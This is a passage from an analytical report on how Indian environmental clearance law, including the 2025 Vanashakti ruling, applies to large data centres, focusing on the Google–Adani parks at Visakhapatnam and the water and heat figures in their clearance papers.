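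The judges expressly declined to decide any other question, including whether industrial sheds ought to be exempt and who should appraise buildings near protected areas. They also left the ministry free to issue a new notification in the proper way. As an immediate result, the 2006 rules applied again to all item 8(a) projects, as LiveLaw's *The Legal Battle Over EIA Amendments* explains. On 30 April the ministry circulated the judgment for compliance.

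The ministry then issued a notification on 29 January 2025 that restored the 2014 text almost unchanged, including the exemption for industrial sheds. Vanashakti, another environmental group, challenged it in the Supreme Court, which suspended it during the case. The delay affected ordinary building projects across the country. In Maharashtra alone, 700 projects were waiting for a decision, according to a lawyer on the government's side.

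On 5 August 2025 the Supreme Court of India struck down the exemption and upheld the rest of the notification. Chief Justice B.R. Gavai, writing for himself and Justice K. Vinod Chandran, wrote that any construction of more than 20,000 square metres "will naturally have an effect on the environment", whatever the building is for. The government had argued that its guidelines would make exempt buildings follow good environmental practice. Gavai replied that the guidelines did not provide for assessment by an expert body, and he found no rational reason to treat industrial and educational buildings differently from others.

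The judgment is the firmest legal basis for requiring clearance from large data centres. A developer can no longer avoid item 8(a) by calling a data centre an industrial shed. But the judgment is of limited use to people who want stricter rules. The court treated buildings alike because of the effects of constructing them, so it did not need to consider whether a building full of servers deserves closer scrutiny than a school of the same size.

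### Does the General Condition apply to data centres?

The General Condition, which sends some Category B projects to the central government, currently applies within 5 kilometres of a protected wildlife area, a critically polluted area, an eco-sensitive area, or a state or international boundary. The distance is 10 kilometres for thermal power plants, industrial estates and a few other kinds of project.

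For years it was unclear whether the General Condition applied to buildings. The rule refers to "any project or activity" in Category B, which seems to include buildings. But the schedule also has a column for conditions, which lists the General Condition for many kinds of project. In 2006 that column did not list it for item 8.

The 2014 amendment stated that the General Condition did not apply to item 8. When the Kerala High Court quashed the amendment, it again became unclear whether the condition applied. On 9 August 2024, the Bhopal bench of the National Green Tribunal held that the General Condition did cover building projects, so those near protected areas needed clearance from the central government. This order was one of the reasons for the January 2025 notification, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court holds State authorities responsible for grant of environmental clearances*.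 The notification again stated that the General Condition does not apply to item 8(a) or 8(b).

In *Vanashakti*, the group's lawyer argued that the General Condition had covered buildings from the start and that the ministry was weakening the law. The Supreme Court of India disagreed, holding that the General Condition applies only where the government included it in the conditions column, which it had never done for buildings. The judges added that the central ministry could not handle building projects from the whole country, and that state authorities were expert bodies better placed to study projects in their own states.

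The court's reading of the 2006 text is persuasive but open to dispute. If the General Condition covered every Category B project automatically, the ministry would not have needed to write "General Condition shall apply" beside so many entries. The opposing view reads the word "any" literally. The choice between the two readings hardly matters for a new project, because the 2025 notification explicitly excludes item 8 and the court has upheld it.

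The practical argument about state authorities is weaker for data centres than for flats. India has thousands of housing projects but very few gigawatt data centres, so the central ministry could appraise the largest data centres without being overwhelmed. That would be a reason to change the rule, but it doesn't affect what the rule currently requires.

On 12 September 2025, a different bench of the Supreme Court of India followed *Vanashakti* in *CREDAI v. Union of India*. It disposed of property developers' appeals over the General Condition on the basis of that August ruling, according to the legal database Casemine.

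LiveLaw's *Confederation of Real Estate Developers of India CREDAI Vs Vanashakti* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court withdrew a different judgment, also called "Vanashakti", in November 2025. That judgment had barred the government from granting clearance to projects after work had begun. It did not concern item 8, and its withdrawal did not affect the August 2025 ruling.

Campaigners at Visakhapatnam nevertheless relied on the General Condition in 2026, when EAS Sarma and the Human Rights Forum both argued that parks close to the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary had to go to the central government. They cited a distance of 10 kilometres, which originally applied to all projects but now applies only to the listed kinds. The third park is 0.86 kilometres from the sanctuary, so it would be well within range if the General Condition applied.

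Their argument fails for a data centre that qualifies only under item 8, because the General Condition does not apply to it. The state authority decides even if the site is next to a sanctuary. The General Condition does apply to thermal power plants, which fall under a different entry, if they are within 10 kilometres of a sanctuary. The central government could therefore still decide on a data centre near a sanctuary if the project included its own gas-fired power station.

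## How was clearance given to the Google and Adani data centres in Visakhapatnam?

Andhra Pradesh's state authority cleared all three of the Google and Adani data centre parks as ordinary building projects, two of them nine days after the developer applied. The parks make up an AI hub in and around Visakhapatnam (Vizag), a port city on India's east coast. Google announced the hub in October 2025 and plans to invest $15 billion in it over five years, according to The News Minute's *Andhra HC tells state govt to ensure all clearances for Google-Adani*. Google's partners are the telecoms company Airtel and AdaniConneX, a joint venture between the Adani Group and the data centre company EdgeConneX.

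Google did not apply for clearance itself. The applicants were three companies that Adani Infra (India) Limited owns outright, one for each site.

| | Tarluvada | Rambilli | Adavivaram and Mudasarlova |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | Visakhapatnam | Anakapalli | Visakhapatnam |
| Land allotted | 266.6 acres (108 hectares) | 174.8 acres (71 hectares) | 160 acres (65 hectares) |
| Declared built-up area | About 149,000 sq m | About 149,000 sq m | 122,859 sq m |
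| Power demand | 1,626 MW, together with Rambilli | 1,626 MW, together with Tarluvada | 512 MW |
| Cleared | 18 April 2026 | 18 April 2026 | 10 June 2026 |

Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag* gives the land figures for Tarluvada and Adavivaram, and *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, from the campaign website Stop Dirty Data Centers, gives the one for Rambilli. The figures add up to 601.4 acres, which matches the state's total. The state had originally allotted 480 acres.

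### Nine days for Tarluvada and Rambilli

The two companies applied online on 9 April 2026. The state expert committee discussed both parks the next day, at a meeting with company representatives and their environmental consultant, Pridhvi Envirotech. The state authority granted clearance on 18 April, ten days before Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu was due to lay the foundation stone, The News Minute reported.

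The Notification sets no minimum time, so clearing the parks this quickly was legal. But the committee had about a day to study two parks that would together draw more power than all of India's data centres could in 2025. EAS Sarma, the retired civil servant, said this was too little time for a meaningful appraisal, and he seems to be right. The committee could have asked for more information or visited the sites, but either would normally have taken longer than a day.

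The data centres went from the expert committee to the authority in eight days. By comparison, a 0.279-hectare stone quarry that the committee dealt with on 16 December was considered by the authority in January, at least sixteen days later (SEIAA Andhra Pradesh, 2026). The data centres evidently did not have to queue, though a single quarry over the new year holiday can't establish what is normal.

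On 17 April, the day before the clearances, the state's IT department issued an order granting several concessions that Adani Infra had requested. In the order, the government promised to "facilitate" any clearances the three sites needed from the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary and from a naval submarine base near Rambilli. The state was therefore acting as the project's sponsor while a body whose members it had nominated decided on the application. Sarma alleged that politicians put pressure on the authority. The timing is consistent with that, but also with officials simply giving priority to the state's largest investment.

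### The reserve forest at Tarluvada

In the Tarluvada clearance, the authority acknowledged that nearly 90% of the site falls within the Pedda Chukka Konda Reserve Forest, but disregarded this because a Survey of India map showed no forest on the land. It also noted that Visakhapatnam's divisional forest officer had issued a no-objection certificate.

The map is weak evidence because a reserve forest is land that the government has protected by formal notification, and a topographic map may be incomplete or out of date. The forest officer may have checked the original notification and found that the boundary lay elsewhere, which would be stronger evidence, but the passage quoted by The News Minute relies on the map. Sarma also argued that the land could be a "deemed forest", which the law treats as forest even without a notification.

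If the land is legally forest, the developer needs approval separate from environmental clearance to use it for anything else. For this reason, Sarma asked in letters published as *Flawed environmental clearances for Vizag Data Centre Projects must be revoked* (2026) that the central government's Forest Advisory Committee examine the project.

### The conditions

The authority required the two parks to treat their effluent, follow the rules on solid and electronic waste, put solar panels on a third of the roof, and plant trees along the approach roads. These conditions would suit an office block, but they do little about the main effects of a data centre. Solar panels produce roughly 0.2 kilowatts per square metre in full sun. Even if each park's entire floor area were on a single storey, panels on a third of the roof would produce about 10 megawatts at midday, just over 1% of the 813 megawatts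 that each park would need on average.

The Human Rights Forum read the clearance orders, the committee's minutes and the developer's environmental management plans, which describe how a developer will handle things such as waste, dust and water. It found the papers for the two parks almost identical and called them "template-based submissions". Some repetition is reasonable because the buildings seem to be nearly identical, but it is less reasonable in descriptions of the surroundings. Tarluvada is 1.53 kilometres from a wildlife sanctuary, and Rambilli is in another district, with different forests and groundwater.

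The local water supply is a particular concern. On 1 April 2026, Visakhapatnam district had the least groundwater available for use of any district in the state, according to Mongabay-India's *India bets on data centres even as water, energy use concerns mount* (2026). The two parks have a declared requirement of 446 kilolitres of fresh water a day from the state's rural water supply department. The plausibility of that figure depends on how the parks are cooled.

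### What Category B2 removed

The Human Rights Forum said that putting the parks in Category B2 removed the EIA report, the scoping stage, the public hearing and any structured opportunity for residents to object. The Forum is right that it removed the report and scoping. As a result, nobody had to measure conditions at the sites before construction and predict how the parks would change them, and the committee never drew up a list of questions for the developer to answer.

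The parks would have had no hearing even in Category B1, because building and township projects are exempt. Only Category A could have led to one, which helps to explain why campaigners have argued so hard for that category.

### Was item 8(a) the right entry?

On floor area, yes. Each of the first two parks is about 1,000 square metres short of the item 8(b) threshold.

Campaigners have said little about land area, which raises a better question about the clearances. All three allotments exceed 50 hectares, the other threshold in item 8(b), and Tarluvada's is more than 100 hectares. If the project at each site covers the whole allotment, all three parks should have been placed in Category B1.

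The developer may have a good answer, because the Tarluvada clearance refers to a first phase, which could occupy less than 50 hectares. Neither The News Minute nor the Human Rights Forum gives the site area declared in the two April applications.

For the third park, the Human Rights Forum did find area figures, but they conflict. The developer put the footprint at 119.4 acres (48.3 hectares) but also referred to an allotment of about 160 acres (65 hectares). The limit is 50 hectares, so the park falls under item 8(a) on the first figure and item 8(b) on the second. The Forum pointed out the inconsistency in its objection of 19 May but didn't mention the limit. Which item applies probably depends on how the developer uses the other 40 acres. Land used for roads, substations or cooling yards would be part of the project, but unused land might not be.

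Sarma also argued that the authority should have considered the three parks together. Their combined floor area is about 421,000 square metres, nearly three times the item 8(b) limit, so a single application would have needed an EIA report.

The sites could be treated as one project because they have the same ultimate owner and main customer, were announced together, and would draw on the same strained regional water supply. But they are in separate villages and two districts, and each has its own buildings, neighbours and applicant. The Notification's definition of built-up area does not make clear where one project ends and another begins. A court could rule either way, though it would probably be reluctant to merge sites that don't touch. The authority could have considered the combined effects without merging the applications, because the application form includes a question about cumulative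 effects with other projects planned nearby.

Nothing made public explains how Adani chose the sizes of its parks. The company had a reason to stay below the limit, because a larger park would have needed an EIA report. Two parks are just below it, at 149,000 square metres each, which suggests the choice may have been deliberate, but this is weaker evidence if the developer used one design for both. The third park's floor area is 18% below the limit, although its declared land area is only 3% below. Designing a building to fit under a legal threshold is lawful.

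A second phase of almost any size at Tarluvada should take the park over the limit, bring it under item 8(b) and require an EIA report. The first phase might already be running by then.

### The park beside the reservoir

The third park, at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova, has attracted the most opposition because it is close to the Kambalakonda sanctuary, which is home to leopards and pangolins. According to the developer's papers, the park is 860 metres from the sanctuary and 450 metres from the eco-sensitive zone around it. An appeal against the clearance gives these distances as 750 and 470 metres.

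The site is also immediately uphill of the Mudasarlova reservoir, which supplies drinking water to the city, according to the appeal described in Thyagarajan's *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* (2026). The Human Rights Forum's *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova* puts the distance to the reservoir at 120 metres. The Forum's strongest complaint is that the clearance of 10 June does not discuss the reservoir's catchment, the land from which rain drains into it. The Forum asked why the authority gave no explanation if the park poses no danger to the reservoir.

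Excavating a hillside can send soil into the water below or change the course of streams, whatever the building is for. Campaigners had raised this issue before the clearance, so the authority had a chance to answer. An environmental impact assessment (EIA) would have been the obvious way to study this, but the committee could also have looked into it for a B2 project, which doesn't require an EIA.

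Work may also have begun before environmental clearance was granted. In The News Minute's *HRF challenges legality of Adani-Google Vizag data centre, demands immediate stop*, members of the Forum who visited on 18 May, more than three weeks before the clearance, described trees being cleared. The Forum later said that levelling and tree felling had been under way since at least February. On 8 May the divisional forest officer gave permission to clear growth from 160 acres, but the Notification bars developers from preparing land before they have environmental clearance, and a forest officer can't waive that rule. If the Forum is right about the dates and the work was for this project, it was probably a breach. Those responsible could face penalties, but the breach wouldn't in itself show that the later clearance was wrong.

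### The argument for central appraisal

Sarma wrote to the environment ministry's top official on 25 and 28 April, asking the ministry to revoke the two clearances and appraise the parks itself. Those letters, the Human Rights Forum's objection and the later appeal all rely mainly on the General Condition. In August 2025, the Supreme Court ruled out that argument for projects that qualify only under item 8.

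The General Condition might not have applied to Rambilli even under the old rule. Sarma listed six forests nearby, the closest 1.3 kilometres away, but the condition refers to areas protected under wildlife law, which don't automatically include reserve forests. Sarma also cited the national groundwater agency's finding that Rambilli's groundwater was critically polluted, but the condition refers to a separate list of critically polluted areas notified by the Central Pollution Control Board.

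The Human Rights Forum accused the third park's developer of a "material misstatement" for answering "No" to the application form's question about whether the General Condition applied. That answer was correct under the Supreme Court's ruling. The developer also answered "No" to a question about the Wildlife (Protection) Act. This is more debatable because a sanctuary is so close, but the developer disclosed the distance elsewhere in its papers, so concealment would be hard to prove.

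In April the Forum conceded that the "legal letter may have been followed". That was more accurate than its claim in May that the state committee had no jurisdiction.

### The High Court cases

In the first court case, Nethala Nageswara Rao, a district president of the small Jai Bheem Bharat Party, challenged the allegedly free allotment of about 480 acres of land, and the Andhra Pradesh High Court issued notices to the state and the companies, according to The Hans India's *HC questions free land allotment to Adani firms*.

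In a broader petition in the summer, Bolisetty Satyanarayana, national convenor of the water conservation group Jal Biradari, asked the court to cancel both the environmental clearance and the allotment of the 160 acres of Simhachalam temple land at Adavivaram, according to The New Indian Express's *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026). On 3 August, the court moved the hearing from 2 September to 24 August because Satyanarayana said that levelling and tree felling were continuing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *High Court Advances Hearing Over Data Centres Near Kambalakonda Sanctuary* (2026).

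At that hearing Satyanarayana asked for an order to stop work, but Chief Justice Lisa Gill's bench did not grant one. It directed the state to ensure that construction went ahead only with all the necessary permissions, and to file a single reply covering all the departments involved. The state's lawyer said that officials were exercising "care and caution" and acting within the law, according to the court's order quoted in Pratap (2026), *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*. The state also replied that the temple had leased its land to a state industrial agency for about 260 million rupees a year and had not given it up.

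Satyanarayana's lawyer also argued that the clearance covers the construction of a building but not the operation of a data centre, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra HC seeks clarity on clearances for Google-Adani's $15 bn data centre*. This is a largely accurate description of the system, but a weak ground for cancelling the clearance, because the schedule does not require clearance for running a data centre. The lawyer's other argument was that Google's name does not appear in the clearances. This probably doesn't matter much either, since the Adani company is carrying out the project.

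*PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* (Verma, 2026) reported on the case in mid-September, when it was still open. The court does not seem to have ruled since.

### The appeal to the National Green Tribunal

Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, has appealed to the National Green Tribunal against the June clearance. By 16 October the Tribunal had asked the central government to respond and had set the next hearing for 26 October. The press seems to have reported nothing about that hearing, so its outcome is unclear.

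Rao's main legal point is again that the sanctuary's proximity calls for central appraisal, and the Supreme Court's ruling binds the Tribunal on that. The other grounds, as Thyagarajan describes them, look stronger:

- Excavation could block seven natural streams that feed the reservoir, and the authority cleared the park without an independent study of the water flows or the catchment.
- The forest officer allowed the clearing of 160 acres without the approvals that forest law requires.
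- The appraisal gave too little attention to electricity, water and the noise that nearby residents would hear.

The argument about streams is probably the strongest of these. It concerns a specific risk to the public that the authority could have examined under the existing rules, so the Tribunal can uphold it without deciding how the law should treat data centres.

The appeal covers only the smallest of the three parks. The law allows thirty days to appeal against a clearance, and the Tribunal can extend this by at most sixty. For Tarluvada and Rambilli, that period ended around mid-July. Unless someone filed in time, the clearances for these two larger parks are now much harder to challenge.

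### How the state, Google and Adani have replied

On 6 August, the day the environment ministry replied to Parliament, Tuoi Tre News published a Reuters report, *Google's $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026), with responses from the state and Google. The state denied fast-tracking the project without weighing the risks to water and wildlife. It called the activists' concerns incorrect and misleading, but said that protest was their democratic right and promised "suitable redressal" if any claims proved legitimate. Google said it would follow the applicable laws and use "advanced air cooling to protect vital local water resources". Adani did not respond, though its environmental management plan places the third park outside the sanctuary's eco-sensitive zone, which its critics do not dispute.

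The state's ruling Telugu Desam Party gave a fuller defence in October through its spokesperson Vijay Kumar Neelayapalem. In The Pioneer's *TDP urges AP people to thwart conspiracies around data centre projects* (2026), Neelayapalem argued that:

- the data centres would take no water from the city's drinking supply;
- they would use closed-loop cooling and recycled greywater;
- Adani would supply them with renewable power, without affecting households;
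- the state pollution control board would have to approve both construction and operation, and would monitor the sites;
- the campaign put 1.5 trillion rupees of investment at risk.

The pollution board's role is a safeguard, but it is separate from environmental clearance. The High Court declined to stop construction while it heard the case, and told the state to make sure the permissions were in order. Neelayapalem went too far in saying that the court had permitted construction because there was no evidence of environmental destruction. The spokesperson also said Singh had told Parliament that a water balance report "has been issued", but Singh had described what appraisals of building projects consider in general. The published accounts of his reply do not mention Visakhapatnam.

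The water figures are hard to reconcile. Neelayapalem said the data centres would receive 3.5 thousand million cubic feet of water from Polavaram, a dam project on the Godavari river, out of a share reserved for irrigation and industry. If this is a yearly amount, it comes to about 271,000 kilolitres a day, nearly 400 times the 692 kilolitres of fresh water a day that the three parks together declared they need. The larger figure may include other companies' data centres, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

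Jobs are another part of the defence. The Reuters report gives an estimate of up to 188,000 for the project. The clearance papers list 575 permanent positions at Tarluvada and 650 at Rambilli, according to the Human Rights Forum. The counts may both be right, since the Reuters figure presumably includes construction and jobs at other businesses, but the clearance papers are a better guide to how many people will work at the sites.

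The best defence of the clearances, which neither the party nor the companies have spelled out, is that if the site areas were really below 50 hectares, the state authority put the parks in the category that the schedule prescribes and met every deadline. It could have asked harder questions, but the law did not require it to ask most of them.

### Protests and the November elections

Construction has continued throughout. Reuters found earthmovers at work on 3 August, and in October *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026) described excavators clearing forest and farmland.

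Opposition has grown at the same time. Marchers in Visakhapatnam have carried banners reading "We cannot drink DATA". The city already rations water because it receives 410 million litres a day and needs 480 million. Not all the critics want the project stopped. Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push* (2026) reports that speakers at a meeting held by the local group Green Visakha supported investment but wanted an independent review of all the data centres planned for the area, which total about 6,500 megawatts.

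The News Minute's *HRF condemns Vizag police curbs on campaigns against hyperscale data centres* (2026) reported that in August the Human Rights Forum condemned the police for preventing citizens' groups and left-wing parties from campaigning locally. The state government also tried to restrict social media posts against the data centres. These curbs matter more because there was no public hearing, so residents had no official stage at which to object.

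In local elections on 4 and 5 November, two farmers, Alla Saroja and Godla Seshagiri, won wards in Bhogapuram as independents after campaigning against a data centre that another company, Reliance, plans to build there. *From US midterms to AP local body polls* (Meenakshi and Singaravel, 2026) reports that activists also tried to make data centres an issue in Visakhapatnam's city election. Two ward victories over a different project are weak evidence of opinion across the region, but they show that opposing a data centre can win votes in a place where one is planned.

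## Do the clearance papers account for water and heat?

The clearance papers account for water only in part and hardly account for heat, judging by what campaigners and journalists have published from them. Kirti Vardhan Singh told Parliament in August that the appraisal of a building project considers the availability of fresh water and a water balance report. This describes the procedure accurately. The application form for building projects attached to the 2006 Notification calls for a breakdown of water needs by use, the sources of the water and a water balance. It also calls for details of air-conditioning loads, chiller specifications and whether the building will create a heat island, a patch of air warmer than its surroundings.

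A developer of flats can easily answer these questions. For a data centre, the answers depend almost entirely on the cooling system, which critics in both Telangana and Andhra Pradesh say developers have not described.

### The Telangana submission

Scientists for People, a group of scientists and academics, sent a detailed critique to Telangana's state authority on 8 May 2026. It covers data centres at Raviryal, Chandanvelly, Meerkhanpet, Peddavedu and Manchanpally, including projects linked to Amazon Data Services and the Indian operator CtrlS, according to Counterview's *Scientists flag 'serious omissions' in Telangana data centre environmental clearances*. The group objected that the authority had treated the data centres as ordinary buildings under item 8(a).

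The group complained mainly about the environmental management plans, saying the developers had not disclosed what cooling technology they would use, how much water and electricity it would need, how much heat it would release, what its wastewater would contain or how much refrigerant might leak. It also said that the groundwater data dated from 2011–2012, and that nobody had studied the cluster's combined effect on water, electricity and the regional climate.

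The group called the appraisal "scientifically void" for these reasons. That may go too far, because the developers could have supplied some of the missing information in their application forms or at a committee meeting. But the figures for Peddavedu, the group's case study, need explaining. The developer declared a power demand of 278 megawatts and 110 diesel generators of 3,500 kilovolt-amperes each. It put total water use at 302.1 kilolitres a day, of which 290 were for watering greenery and 12.1 for domestic use.

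Those two uses add up exactly to the total, so the project has a water balance of the kind Singh described, but the balance has no entry for cooling. The 12.1 KLD is probably all for staff, since it would supply about 270 people at 45 litres each a day, the usual planning figure for Indian offices.

Counterview reported no reply from the state authority or the companies, and none of them seems to have published one since.

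### Can a 278-megawatt data centre use so little water?

Yes, if it uses dry cooling. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat when it evaporates, and a megawatt is one megajoule per second. If the site ran at full power and removed all its heat by evaporation, it would need:

278 megajoules per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2.4 megajoules per kilogram ≈ 10 million kilograms a day

That is about 10,000 KLD, or 33 times the total water the developer declared. The 12.1 KLD for domestic use could remove only about a third of a megawatt of heat.

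This is a rough figure for a site with evaporative cooling. Actual water use would be lower because some of the heat in a cooling tower warms the air directly and servers rarely all run at full power, but the operator must also regularly drain and replace some of the tower's water to stop salts building up, which raises it. These corrections might change the figure by about a third, but they could not bring it close to 302 KLD.

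Scientists for People wrote that managing so much heat with almost no cooling water was "scientifically impossible" unless the site used dry cooling or the developer had withheld data. The first exception matters because dry coolers are a standard technology. According to Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst*, CtrlS says it saves 119,662 kilolitres of water a year by switching from water-cooled to air-cooled systems, but does not say how many of its data centres have switched.

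The research firm Rystad Energy estimates that dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing but needs another 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*. That range looks high. Sharad Agarwal of Sify told Mongabay India that total electricity use at Indian data centres was heading towards 1.3 times the computing load, which leaves only 0.3 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of computing for cooling and everything else. If Rystad is right and the 278 megawatts covers the whole Peddavedu site, dry cooling would use between 64 and 118 megawatts of it.

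Hot weather makes dry cooling harder because a dry cooler can't bring water below the temperature of the outside air, and summer afternoons in Telangana often exceed 40°C. Liquid cooling on the chips helps, since it can work with fairly warm water. Some operators also spray water into the incoming air on the hottest days. Such a site might use very little water over a year but use much of it in May, when reservoirs are low. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, warned Down To Earth that annual averages hide peaks that can strain local water systems.

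The low figure for Peddavedu is therefore possible, but the state expert committee could not have verified it without knowing how the site would be cooled. The developer could resolve most of the uncertainty by naming the cooling system and stating how much water it would use on the hottest day of the year.

### The same test at Visakhapatnam

The first two Google and Adani parks, with a combined demand of 1,626 megawatts, would need about 58,500 kilolitres of water a day if evaporation removed all their heat. The developer declared 446 kilolitres of fresh water a day for the two parks, less than 1% of that amount.

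The 446 KLD works out to about 0.01 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity the parks would use at full power. Down To Earth notes that Amazon Web Services reported regional averages in 2025 ranging from 0.02 in Stockholm to 2.85 in Jakarta. The comparison is loose because Amazon counts the water it withdraws and divides it by computing load alone. But Visakhapatnam's climate is far more like Jakarta's than Stockholm's, so 0.01 would be remarkably low for any system that relied on evaporation.

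The parks' 1,225 permanent staff would need about 55 KLD at the office rate. The remaining 390 KLD or so could be for gardens, as at Peddavedu, or for topping up the cooling system. Even if all of that remaining water evaporated to cool servers, it would remove only about 11 megawatts of heat.

Either the parks will use almost no fresh water for cooling, or the declared figure leaves cooling out. There is some evidence for each. Google has promised air cooling, which would explain the low figure. But Mongabay India, which obtained a copy of the clearance for Tarluvada, reported that it gives no figure for water use during the operating phase. Gutta Rohith, an advocate with the Human Rights Forum, told the outlet that the clearance specifies neither the source nor the amount of cooling water. Google did not answer the outlet's questions.

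Seawater is another possible coolant, since Andhra Pradesh's data centre policy promotes it, but it is unclear whether Tarluvada would use any. It would save fresh water but require intake and discharge pipes along the coast, which would affect marine life and fishing.

Google's record elsewhere gives some reason for doubt. Its data centres consumed about 31 billion litres of water in 2024, and Rystad found that Google's disclosures point to substantially higher water use per kilowatt-hour than its main rivals report. But companies choose cooling systems site by site, so a global average is a poor guide to water use at one campus.

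### The minister's figure

The state government has given a far larger figure. On 19 August 2026, Andhra Pradesh's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, told the state assembly that the 6.5 gigawatts of data centres planned around Visakhapatnam would need about 3 thousand million cubic feet of water a year, according to domain-b's *Andhra minister rejects concerns over Vizag data centres' water use* (2026). That is about 233,000 kilolitres a day (KLD), more than half of what the city currently receives. The yearly total is also about 40% more than all the groundwater available in Visakhapatnam district in April, which Mongabay India put at 2.12 thousand million cubic feet.

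Lokesh said the water would come from the industrial share of the Polavaram dam project. He also promised separate pipelines for the data centres and said modern cooling could reduce consumption, according to Yo! Vizag's *Water crisis unlikely in Vizag, says Lokesh* (2026). If the dam and pipelines work as promised, the data centres need not use the city's tap water supply, so his claim that they will cause no water crisis could be true even with the larger figure.

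His number is also very close to the physical calculation. Removing 6,500 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 234,000 KLD, and 3 thousand million cubic feet a year is 233,000 KLD. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that someone in the state government assumed every data centre would run at full power and use evaporative cooling. NYOOOZ's *Visakhapatnam data-centre debate puts water and power readiness in focus* (2026) reports that a speaker at a public meeting in the city in December gave a similar rate, 40 million litres a day for a 1-gigawatt water-cooled site. The calculation gives 36 million, not counting the water that cooling towers have to drain.

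In proportion to their power demand, the first two parks' share of Lokesh's figure would be about 58,000 KLD, some 130 times what the developer declared. (The ruling party's October figure of 3.5 thousand million cubic feet probably also refers to all the planned data centres, which would make the gap slightly wider.) Several explanations are possible:

- The state may have reserved enough water for the worst case, which would be sensible when sizing a pipeline.
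- The Google and Adani parks may use dry cooling while other companies' data centres use evaporation. If the three parks took almost no water, the remaining 4.4 gigawatts or so would have about 2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is high but within the normal range.
- The clearance papers may cover water for people and plants only.

The first two could both be true without anyone having misled the state authority. The third would mean the authority cleared the parks without considering their main use of water. Lokesh spoke four months after the April clearances, so the committee couldn't have compared his figure with the developer's. But it could have done the same calculation in about a minute from the power demand in the application, and asked the developer to explain the result.

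### The September reassurance

The central government has responded to such concerns by saying that new data centres barely use water. On 15 September a senior official told Business Standard that the belief they will drain local supplies is "flawed" and based on older evaporative systems. The official said modern facilities recirculate their water in closed loops and use air cooling or liquid cooling on the chips, which cuts daily demand to "near zero".

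The report does not name the official and gives no measurements, list of sites or study to support the claim. The claim is technically sound for sites that release their heat through dry coolers, but misleading for sites that pair a closed loop with evaporative towers. The official also said efforts were under way to make all new data centres use these systems, which implies that some otherwise would not.

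A water ministry official has described the technology differently. The Hitavada's *AI, cloud boom raise water concerns* reports that the official, replying to a campaign group called the NatConnect Foundation, said data centres were adopting advanced cooling systems, including adiabatic cooling, which evaporates water.

The official's account of Visakhapatnam is also hard to follow. The official said the data centres there would mostly use industrial wastewater, treated sewage or desalinated seawater, but also that all their industrial water would come from the Godavari and Polavaram diversions, which carry river water. Perhaps the river water is a backup. Either way, the city would have no reason to set aside 3 thousand million cubic feet a year for data centres that needed almost no water. The official may be right about Google's parks and Lokesh about the region as a whole, but neither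 has explained how the two accounts fit together.

### How much water do India's data centres use?

Nobody knows with much confidence how much cooling water India's data centres will need, and the most widely quoted estimate is probably far too high. On 3 December 2026, The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), an Indian research institute, and the pump manufacturer Grundfos published a white paper on the sector. It projects that cooling water demand will rise from 150 billion litres in 2026 to 358 billion in 2030, as capacity grows from 1.5 to 8 gigawatts and annual electricity use reaches 45 terawatt-hours (Das 2026, *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030*).

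Dividing the 2030 water figure by the electricity figure gives about 8 litres per kilowatt-hour. Removing all the heat from one kilowatt-hour by evaporation takes only 1.5 litres, or perhaps 2 including the water drained from the cooling tower. The projected water use is therefore four or five times what the data centres would need if they all cooled entirely by evaporation.

A wider definition might explain part of this, since some estimates add the water used by power stations to the data centre's own. But Indian rules allow an older coal plant 3.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, so even a grid made up entirely of such plants would bring the total to only about 5.5 litres. The figure might also include the same water each time it passes through a cooling tower, though it would be odd to call that demand. Das describes the figure simply as cooling water.

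The water and electricity figures more likely come from different sources. In November 2025, a year before the white paper, the BBC's *India's data centre boom confronts a looming water challenge* reported a rise from 150 to 358 billion litres. Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem*, a study by the think tank CEEW and the consultancy Systemiq, trace the 150 billion to Mordor Intelligence, a market research company. The electricity projection resembles one in Deloitte's *Powering Asia Pacific's data centre boom*, which forecasts 8 to 10 gigawatts by 2030 and an additional 40 to 45 terawatt-hours.

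Sources also give the 150 billion figure for different years. Tripathi and colleagues give it for 2024, the German broadcaster DW for 2025 and TERI for 2026. Capacity was growing quickly over this period, so all three are probably repeating one estimate.

World totals make the figure look even less likely. Rystad estimates that the world's data centres directly consumed 222 billion litres of water for cooling in 2025. The figure would mean that India used two-thirds of that water with about 3% of global capacity. Arup, an engineering firm, cites a larger International Energy Agency estimate of 560 billion litres a year worldwide, but India's share would still be more than a quarter.

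Tripathi and colleagues also cite the agency's figure of about 2 million litres a day for a typical 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts of capacity would use about 11 billion litres a year, less than a tenth of the study's national total.

Operators' own reports are consistent with this. STT, NTT, Sify, CtrlS and Nxtra have about 66% of India's operating capacity. Their latest usable annual water figures, collected by Down To Earth, add up to about 1.8 billion litres, even with NTT's data centres in other countries included. Scaling that up to the whole industry gives about 2.7 billion litres a year.

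These reports are poor evidence by themselves. They cover different years, and some count water withdrawn while others count water consumed. Sify's figure fell from 6.1 billion litres to 0.3 billion in a single year, and using the earlier figure would raise the national total to about 11.5 billion. But the errors would have to be enormous for the true total to be 150 billion.

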